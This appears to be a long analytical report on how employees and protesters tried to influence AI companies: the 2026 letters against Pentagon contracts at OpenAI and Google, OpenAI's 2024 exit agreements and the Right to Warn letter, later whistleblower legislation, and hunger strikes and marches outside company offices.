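The organisers verified that signers were current employees of one of the two companies, but let them keep their names off the public list. About half did so, though they still had to trust strangers, since whoever checked their employment presumably knew who they were. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories to the July 2026 letter on regulation, where only about a quarter are anonymous. Employees may have thought it riskier to oppose the Pentagon than to ask for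 regulation, although the two letters also drew signers from different companies. Anonymity makes it easier to sign but weakens the signature, because managers can't tell whether the person trains Gemini, Google's main AI model, or sells advertising.

The letter spread quickly. The fullest breakdown by company comes from a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

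| Date of count | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| About 27 February | almost 400 | the remainder | over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| 10 March | no breakdown | no breakdown | nearly 900 | Nolan |

The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. On 28 February the Google signers were about 0.3% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. The OpenAI signers were about 2% of its workforce, if that was already close to the 4,500 reported that summer. Alphabet's percentage understates support among the people who build its models, since most of its staff do other work. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote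 to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Turner, who organised that appeal, says it gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI's leaders at first seemed to agree with the letter. On 27 February Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed that day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

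OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said the Pentagon would not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract itself allowed use for "all lawful purposes". Its clause on autonomous weapons barred the AI from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

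OpenAI said other safeguards would fill the gap: the models would run only in the cloud, not on a weapon, the company would control its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would be involved. It also said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later.

The promise about surveillance also had a weakness, because "lawful" covers many kinds of surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

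On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The ban now explicitly covered personal data bought from commercial sources. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

This change was substantive because it addressed a specific gap, but it left a good deal out. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may allow surveillance that officials describe as incidental. Outside the United States, the change protected only US nationals, and OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause. Outsiders also had to rely on the company's description of the rest of the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing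 the contract.

The influence of staff on the amendment is difficult to judge. Nolan reported that OpenAI faced dissent from employees and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement. OpenAI said it added the new language to make its principles as clear as possible. The letter's signers had asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and OpenAI signed a deal a day after the first count. Staff probably helped to win the amendment, but they were one part of a much larger public reaction.

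### Google's classified deal

Google did not sign for another two months, which gave its employees more time. On 9 March more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief (a submission by people who are not parties to a case) supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organised the brief, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures.

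The brief did affect the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that said some officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. A former official said the brief had added to their worry that the company could withdraw again. So the 2018 protest was still affecting negotiations eight years later. But the Pentagon's hesitation did not mean that Google would refuse the work, and Google's managers may have responded by trying harder to look dependable.

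Turner had meanwhile concluded that petitions would not be enough. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. He focused on Dean, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The two had lunch on 17 March, and Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review contracts. Dean did not take up the idea.

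Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight rules. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Some of their junior colleagues liked it, according to Turner, but the senior staff never gave him an answer.

At a conference in Paris in February, Turner also asked leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support Anthropic publicly, hoping to influence DeepMind staff who respected those leaders. They promised to poll members on a statement, but by his account neither the poll nor the statement appeared.

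Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least some binding limits in the contract. The lack of such limits doesn't prove this, because Pichai could have refused, or Dean could have won something that outsiders cannot see. Turner's account is first-hand and detailed, but the executives he criticises may remember these events differently.

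Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April by amending an existing contract. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to reject classified military work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Managers had almost certainly made the decision by the time the letter appeared, so its failure is weak evidence of what the same 600 signatures might have achieved in March.

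Employees kept signing the letter after the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had about a thousand signatures by early May, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce. Management did not reopen the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

The Next Web reported that the agreement includes a line that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance but Google's did not, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its text.

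Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). It did so on 11 February, about two weeks before "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared, so the withdrawal can't have been a concession to the letter. Google was apparently still willing to turn down work that was plainly about weapons, while it sold the military a general-purpose model with few limits.

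### Who resigned

Fewer Google employees are known to have resigned over the 2026 deal than over Maven. Turner left on 9 June, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced his resignation the same month and complained that nobody was debating or communicating the decision inside the company.

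Two more employees left DeepMind in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her reasons included the deal and Google's work for Israel's military. According to BBC reporting relayed by 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, the researcher Andreas Kirsch said Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings. Google replied that it followed a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and gave staff safe ways to raise concerns. The BBC also spoke to others preparing to leave.

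Dean left in August, but that departure shouldn't be added to the list because, as Turner acknowledges, no public information connects it to the Pentagon. DeepMind also had many other problems at the time. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that news of Dean's departure broke minutes after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive.

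### Why the outcomes differed

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff signatures | over 4,000 on the Maven petition | 93 on the joint letter by 28 February | about 1,000 on the letter to management |
| Approximate share of workforce | 4.7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Known resignations over the deal | about 12 | at least 1 | at least 4 |
| Result | Google let the contract expire and published a weapons pledge | OpenAI signed, then tightened its surveillance clause | Google signed with weaker limits |

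**Contract size** is a poor explanation. In 2018 Google gave up its bid for a $10 billion contract as well as a small contract that was easier to abandon. Giving up the bid was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Amazon and Microsoft dominated the market and Google might not have won. A direct comparison with the 2026 deal isn't possible because many of its details remain unclear. The larger risk of refusing that deal may have been losing other government business, since three million Pentagon personnel already had access to Gemini on unclassified systems.

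In both 2018 and 2026, a rival was willing to work with the military, and in 2018 Google left anyway. In 2026, unlike in 2018, rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Google decided. xAI had agreed in the same week as the open letter, and OpenAI followed within days. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

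An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose Google's managers expect signing to do 20 points of harm through staff anger. They expect refusing to do 10 points of harm if OpenAI also refuses, but 40 if OpenAI signs and Google has to face the government with only Anthropic beside it. Google should then make the same choice as OpenAI. Once OpenAI has signed, the harm from staff anger would have to more than double to change Google's decision.

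The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" understood this problem and used their letter to tell employees where colleagues at the other company stood. But it was the chief executives who needed to trust each other, and employees could not commit them to anything, however many signed.

**A weaker job market** may have discouraged ordinary engineers from protesting, as the former Google employee quoted by Nolan suggested, but it doesn't explain why hardly any of Google's most sought-after researchers are known to have left over the military deal. They could have found work elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the AI researcher Noam Shazeer was leaving Google again, two years after it had brought him back in a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion. Turner says that OpenAI's safety team approached him and that he declined. Fear may better explain the low number of signatures, since signing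 a letter does not require a new job. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of reprisals and felt watched.

**Control of internal forums** slowed organising but did not prevent it. Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel and received more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google disapproved of organising through large channels, so he privately contacted the people who had reacted about the petition to Dean. This worked within DeepMind but would be laborious for a workforce of nearly 200,000.

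Secrecy about the contract probably hurt the 2026 campaign more than the loss of mailing lists did. Employees were trying to stop Google from signing but didn't know when it would. Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat. In 2018, employees knew the contract existed and had three months to argue about it, and managers could let it expire instead of breaking it.

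The evidence best supports **government pressure** as the main reason for Google's decision. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and still compete for other Pentagon work. In 2026 Google's managers could see what might happen if they refused, because the government had cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a security risk, and Hegseth had initially said that military contractors must stop using its models. A Pentagon memo from January had also given all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use".

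Google's managers could still have refused. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a judge later described the government's labeling of Anthropic as illegal retaliation. Google had also removed its weapons pledge a year before the ultimatum, so its managers probably already wanted this business, or at least wanted to be free to take it. Staff who objected in 2026 were trying to reverse a company strategy, whereas the Maven protesters in 2018 were dealing with a company that had historically avoided most military work.

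OpenAI ended up with tighter wording on surveillance than Google. Pressure from the Pentagon can't explain this difference either, because both companies were dealing with the same officials. Public attention is a more likely reason. OpenAI's deal brought a boycott and days of criticism. Google's attracted much less, even within the company, and the DeepMind researcher thought management hoped people had moved on. Greene's explanation in 2018 was also that a backlash had hurt the company, and King's research on boycotts found that media attention made concessions more likely. Publicity may still be less effective against Google in future, because a ChatGPT subscriber can cancel in a minute, while many of Google's customers depend on it for their email, phones and advertising.

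## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's quick amendment of its Pentagon deal had a precedent. In May 2024, six days after a press report on the practice, the company stopped using exit agreements to silence former staff, as it had done for years. Less than two weeks later, a group of current and former employees published the Right to Warn letter, which achieved much less, though it asked AI companies for much more than this change.

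### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, meaning units of ownership in the company. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people generally regard vested equity as theirs.

Departing OpenAI staff could lose all of this vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign the company's exit papers or signed and then broke the terms. The papers included a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Willison (2024) reproduces the key passage of the Vox article that exposed the agreement.

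OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews the documents Vox obtained. The original contract gave leavers 60 days to sign, but OpenAI told some of them they had seven and discouraged them from consulting a lawyer. Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living contacted Mowshowitz and argued that most of this was standard practice, but even this person thought a seven-day deadline was unacceptable.

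When employees challenged the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that people who didn't sign the exit agreement could be shut out of future tender offers, which are share sales that the company organises. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could in practice sell their shares only in these sales. Anyone shut out would own shares that were worth a lot on paper but that they couldn't sell.

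The secrecy clause stopped former staff from warning those who were still at the company. But it worked only while everyone signed, and many people had to. Exposing the agreement took only one person, whereas a petition may need hundreds to have any effect. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, gives an estimate of more than 500 signers. If each of 500 leavers had only a 1 in 500 chance of refusing and saying so publicly, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 63%.

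### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, but did not mention the exit agreement or what he might lose by refusing to sign it.

In *simeon_c's Shortform*, on the same forum, an outsider suggested that funders could compensate Kokotajlo for refusing to sign, and asked how much money was involved. Kokotajlo replied that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He had wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined.

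The exchange spread widely on Twitter, and on 17 May Kelsey Piper published the Vox investigation. simeon_c thought the discussion had probably given Piper some early hints and might have prompted the article. AIWI points out that Piper has not confirmed this. If the discussion did prompt the article, a post that took an outsider ten minutes to write achieved more than most organised campaigns, but only because Kokotajlo had already refused to sign without anyone campaigning for it.

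### What OpenAI changed within six days

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, according to Piper. The next day Altman apologised publicly and claimed he had not known about the threat to people's equity. On 22 May Vox published documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed, according to Gizmodo.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. The memo implies that Kokotajlo kept his shares, although many accounts describe them as forfeited.

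Altman had said that a team was already fixing the paperwork, and OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun making updates in April. But Mowshowitz pointed to exit papers dated as late as 29 April that still contained the old terms and were signed by the chief operating officer. Without any publicity, OpenAI might well have changed the papers for new leavers that year, but it seems much less likely that it would have written to hundreds of former employees to release them from an agreement they could not mention.

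Mowshowitz doubted that the memo was legally binding without a new contract, and noted that it did not rule out excluding critics from share sales. AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed their release. This is weak evidence that OpenAI kept the others bound, because most people have little reason to announce their release, and the company would have struggled to hide a broken promise to hundreds of people.

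Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. That start date was nine days after OpenAI's memo and three days before the employees' letter appeared, so Anthropic was more likely to be reacting to OpenAI's embarrassment than to the letter.

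### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of DeepMind signed by name. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

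Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after reading about the exit agreements and represented the group without charge. The scandal therefore helped produce the letter as well as the change in the exit papers.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and weaknesses of their systems but have little duty to share it. Employees could have informed the public, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it focused on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. An engineer who thought a model's safety tests were rushed, for instance, might not be able to name any law the company had broken.

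An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee, both of which already existed when the letter came out. Google did not respond to journalists' questions.

### How far companies have met the four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies have come closest to accepting the one on **non-disparagement**, under which they would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with the critic's vested equity. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun dropping their standard non-disparagement clauses before the letter. AIWI reports scores from the January 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.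 OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta and xAI scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.

A score of 0 does not show that a company enforces such agreements. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a book critical of the company. The dispute was not about AI risk, but it is unlikely to reassure AI researchers at Meta.

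The signatories also wanted **a verifiably anonymous process** for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. "Verifiably" presumably means that staff could check that the company could not identify them. No frontier AI company appears to offer all of this. OpenAI's hotline accepts anonymous reports, but its reporting channels go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Transformer calls this a major conflict of interest.

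**A culture of open criticism** is harder to assess, because a company can publish a tolerant policy and still make critics miserable. The signatories wanted staff to be free to raise risks with the public as well as regulators, as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, confirms the right to report to government agencies, which is only part of what the signatories wanted.

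Nanda, who signed the letter by name, still leads a research team at DeepMind. But there is some evidence of deterrence at OpenAI. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and emails, to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. A company is entitled to look for whoever leaked its trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who leaked a safety concern.

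The most demanding principle would protect people from retaliation if they publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should not release more than necessary, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

Executives fear that such a promise would let staff publish trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The objection has some merit, because the letter does not explain who decides whether the other processes have failed. The protection would be weak if the company decided, but letting employees decide would require the company to trust the judgement of everyone it employs. An outside body could decide instead, though few companies would want that. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted this principle.

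California's legislators didn't fully adopt it either. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* asked them to protect employees who go public when a company mishandles an urgent report, and cited the right to warn as a precedent. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes the bill as protecting disclosures to "proper authorities or management".

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

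News emerged in July 2024 that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that, in a letter dated 1 July, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce those rules.

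The complaint went beyond the ban on criticism. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made workers give up whistleblower payments. OpenAI's May memo had dealt with former employees who wanted to criticise the company, a separate issue from current employees contacting a regulator.

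Senator Chuck Grassley's office obtained the letter from the whistleblowers. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for copies of the revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports OpenAI's public response. The company said its policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had updated its documents after voiding the non-disparagement terms in May.

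AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action on the complaint, so nobody can cite it as a legal precedent. The SEC may still have looked into it, since the agency can investigate a complaint and drop it without an announcement.

### Influence on later bills

The best-documented influence is on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gave as background his earlier letter to Altman, which had cited both the Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint. The office of Senator Coons, a co-sponsor, made the same connection in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which complained that AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements had a "chilling effect" that kept staff silent.

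These documents show what the sponsors had in mind, but Grassley might have introduced a similar bill anyway. He had worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s and had objected to restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade. OpenAI's conduct probably affected the timing and gave him a good example. The Right to Warn letter seems to have mattered less to him than the complaint, which took up much more of his letter to Altman.

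The evidence of influence in California is mostly timing. In June 2024 a committee recommended expanding the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and legislators did so, though the governor later vetoed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) notes that the recommendation came shortly after the letter and the Vox report. The bill already had a sponsor and many supporters, so the committee may have had other reasons.

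The link to SB 53, the California law of September 2025, is a little stronger. The law builds on a report by experts the governor convened, and AIWI says the report refers to the signatories' demands. So people who shaped the law knew about the letter. This evidence passes a hoop test in process tracing, but falls well short of showing that the law would have been different without the letter.

Any influence the letter had on SB 53 was also weakened. Opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, and legislators edited them heavily before passing the law, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. AIWI also lists a Michigan bill among those the case influenced, but its only evidence is that the bill has similar provisions.

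AIWI is inconsistent about the effect of Kokotajlo's case. It states in one post that the case "influenced several pieces of legislation", but later in the same post that the direct link to policy is unknown. The second statement fits California better, but it is too cautious for the federal bill, because the sponsors named OpenAI's agreements.

### Why the exit papers changed faster

OpenAI took six days to release its former employees from the non-disparagement terms in their exit agreements. More than two years after the Right to Warn letter, companies have partly met one of its four principles and show little sign of accepting the one on public disclosure. Press exposure, legal risk and staff anger could each explain the difference between these responses.

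Press exposure best fits the dates. Altman apologised the day after the first article, and the much broader release came the day after Vox published the signed documents. But the letter also got a lot of coverage, including a New York Times article on the day it appeared, so publicity alone can't explain the different outcomes. The evidence also differed. Vox had contracts signed by executives, while Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories had an explanation for saying so little, since their agreements forbade them to say more. But their accusations were general enough for OpenAI to answer with a general statement, which it did.

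Legal risk is a weaker explanation. Cancelling vested equity was legally doubtful throughout, but by its own account OpenAI knew about the problem in February and was still using the old terms in late April. The SEC complaint came too late to affect the May decision, though it may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy that October. The Right to Warn letter created almost no legal risk, because its signatories were complaining about things the law allowed.

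Staff anger probably strengthened the effect of the press reports. Some employees "bristled" at the link between their shares and a promise of silence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Everyone at OpenAI would leave eventually, so the exit agreements threatened the savings even of people who had no worries about AI. In this case, owning shares gave staff a reason to side with the company's critics. The Right to Warn letter, by contrast, asked for a right that most employees would never expect to use.

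The effects of press exposure and staff anger are hard to separate, because many employees first learned of the terms from Vox as a result of the secrecy clause. OpenAI called Kokotajlo within three hours, which suggests that the article itself prompted the first reaction, before staff had much time to organise. Staff anger may help explain why an apology wasn't enough.

How much a company had to give up also mattered. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so by agreeing it gave up a threat and some control over its critics, but no money. The letter's signatories wanted companies to give up more, by letting outsiders receive complaints and letting staff publish confidential information. But the small concession doesn't explain why OpenAI decided so quickly in May, since it would have given up just as little in February. The publication of the documents best explains the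 timing.

### Early doubts about the letter

The letter had a sceptical reception. Platformer expected it to disappoint anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations". One reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post predicted that real change to the exit agreements would have to come from the courts, however much public pressure people applied. OpenAI had already altered the agreements without a court order, but the prediction is still a reasonable test of the letter's wider demands.

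The pessimists were mostly right about the companies. At first, OpenAI offered nothing new and Google did not respond, and the main contractual changes had begun before the letter appeared. The pessimists were wrong to expect change from the courts, since no ruling followed and the SEC complaint has no known result. The biggest change came from California's legislature, almost 16 months after the letter, in the form of SB 53's whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* judges them only a partial success, but finds that they greatly increase the number of safety problems staff can report to the authorities. That addresses the signatories' complaint that whistleblower law covered little beyond illegal conduct.

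The letter also gave its signatories a platform. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed it, testified to the US Senate in September 2024 in favour of stronger whistleblower protections. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Lessig represented 12 former OpenAI employees who wanted to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The letter does not deserve credit for everything its signatories and their lawyer did later, because Kokotajlo and Saunders had already left OpenAI and might have spoken out anyway. But it does seem to have achieved something, even though companies have not done most of what it asked.

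## Protests and hunger strikes outside company offices

Unlike the people who signed the Right to Warn letter, most people who protest outside AI companies' offices have never worked for those companies. They have to catch employees' attention as the employees enter or leave the building. Their protests have included a blockade, hunger strikes and marches of a few hundred people. Executives have since said things close to what some protesters asked for, but it is doubtful that the protests were the reason. No departing employee seems to have said publicly that a protest or a call to resign changed their mind.

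PauseAI and Stop AI have organised many of these protests. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to seek a halt to dangerous frontier AI. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In June 2025 PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind in London, accusing the company of breaking earlier promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

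PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience and founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US.

### The blockade and the hunger strikes

On 22 February 2025 Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who said the protest could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*. When the protesters refused to move, officers cited them and cut the chain. A jury later convicted one of them, a 68-year-old woman, of trespassing and other offences.

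Stop AI says it is trying to prevent AI from ending humanity, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. An employee who shared that aim would not have learned what to do next by finding a door locked. The blockade also took place on a Saturday, when few employees were likely to be arriving.

The hunger strikers were harder for staff to miss. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and began living on water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) quotes his call for Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees to immediately stop their reckless actions". He also wanted the company to use its resources to halt the global AI race, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other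 people's lives. On the first day he left a letter with a security guard, asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later he was still there, and Anthropic had not publicly responded.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter's, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In his statement in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on managers and employees "to do everything in their power to stop the race", but his only concrete request was to Demis Hassabis. He asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet planned to continue.

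Trazzi had attended a short PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that protesters put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Coming every day also gives employees more chances to stop and talk. During the strike, Trazzi wrote that people from Google and DeepMind were among those who offered support in the street. He repeated in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), a post introducing his documentary, that the protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind".

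This is probably true, but it comes from the protest's organiser and includes no names, numbers or information about whether the supporters did anything. One sceptic pointed out that some DeepMind staff already thought AI very likely to cause a catastrophe, and wondered what a hunger strike would make them do differently, beyond perhaps talking to colleagues. Mikhail Samin, another critic, thought a hunger strike works only if the target would either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and that a few outsiders were unlikely to achieve either.

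### The marches of 2026

Trazzi later organised marches under the name Stop the AI Race. He made nearly the same request he had made to Hassabis, this time asking the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company does so. Other groups organised marches with different demands.

| Date in 2026 | Offices | Turnout | Main demand |
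|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | up to 500, according to organisers | A pause, and action from the UK government |
| 3 March | OpenAI | about 36 | No AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons |
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | dozens | A conditional pause |
| 11 July | OpenAI and Anthropic | low hundreds | A conditional pause |

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* is the source for the February figure and the account of the 3 March protest. The February march appears to be the London one that PauseAI (2026) describes organising with Pull the Plug. The other three protests were in San Francisco. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) covers the one on 21 March. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march and estimated its size in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). He went because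 the demand was specific and a company could conceivably meet it.

The protesters on 3 March were objecting to OpenAI's Pentagon deal. OpenAI had announced an amendment to that deal the day before, so this protest cannot have caused the amendment.

Both Stop the AI Race marches took place on Saturdays, which is convenient for employees who want to join but a poor time to reach those who don't already agree. The July organisers tried to recruit staff in advance. *You should come to the AI protest*, a LessWrong post addressed to employees of the companies on the route, said that they would be supporting a goal their employers had endorsed in principle, and that California law offers some protection for employees' political activity. It acknowledged that photographs could still cause trouble with an employer and suggested bringing colleagues, because if ten people came, the story would be about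 "employees attending" rather than any one of them. It told those who feared looking like hypocrites that only people building the technology could credibly say they understood it and still wanted to slow down.

These answers address the right worries well, but Sloan doesn't mention in the account whether any employees marched. In another notice, in *Michaël Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi advertised a march starting outside OpenAI at nine on a Thursday morning, a better time to meet staff. Trazzi invited staff to join in asking San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and impose a pause in the city. An employee could support that request without publicly opposing their own company.

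### Calls to resign or refuse work

At the 3 March protest, people chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street outside OpenAI. Platformer's reporter saw a handful of apparent employees walk in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact". OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

The LessWrong post warned staff that they might hear the same chant in July. So some protesters wanted employees to leave their jobs, while others asked them to march as employees and use the credibility their jobs gave them. An employee who joined the march might reasonably have wondered which choice the protesters would respect.

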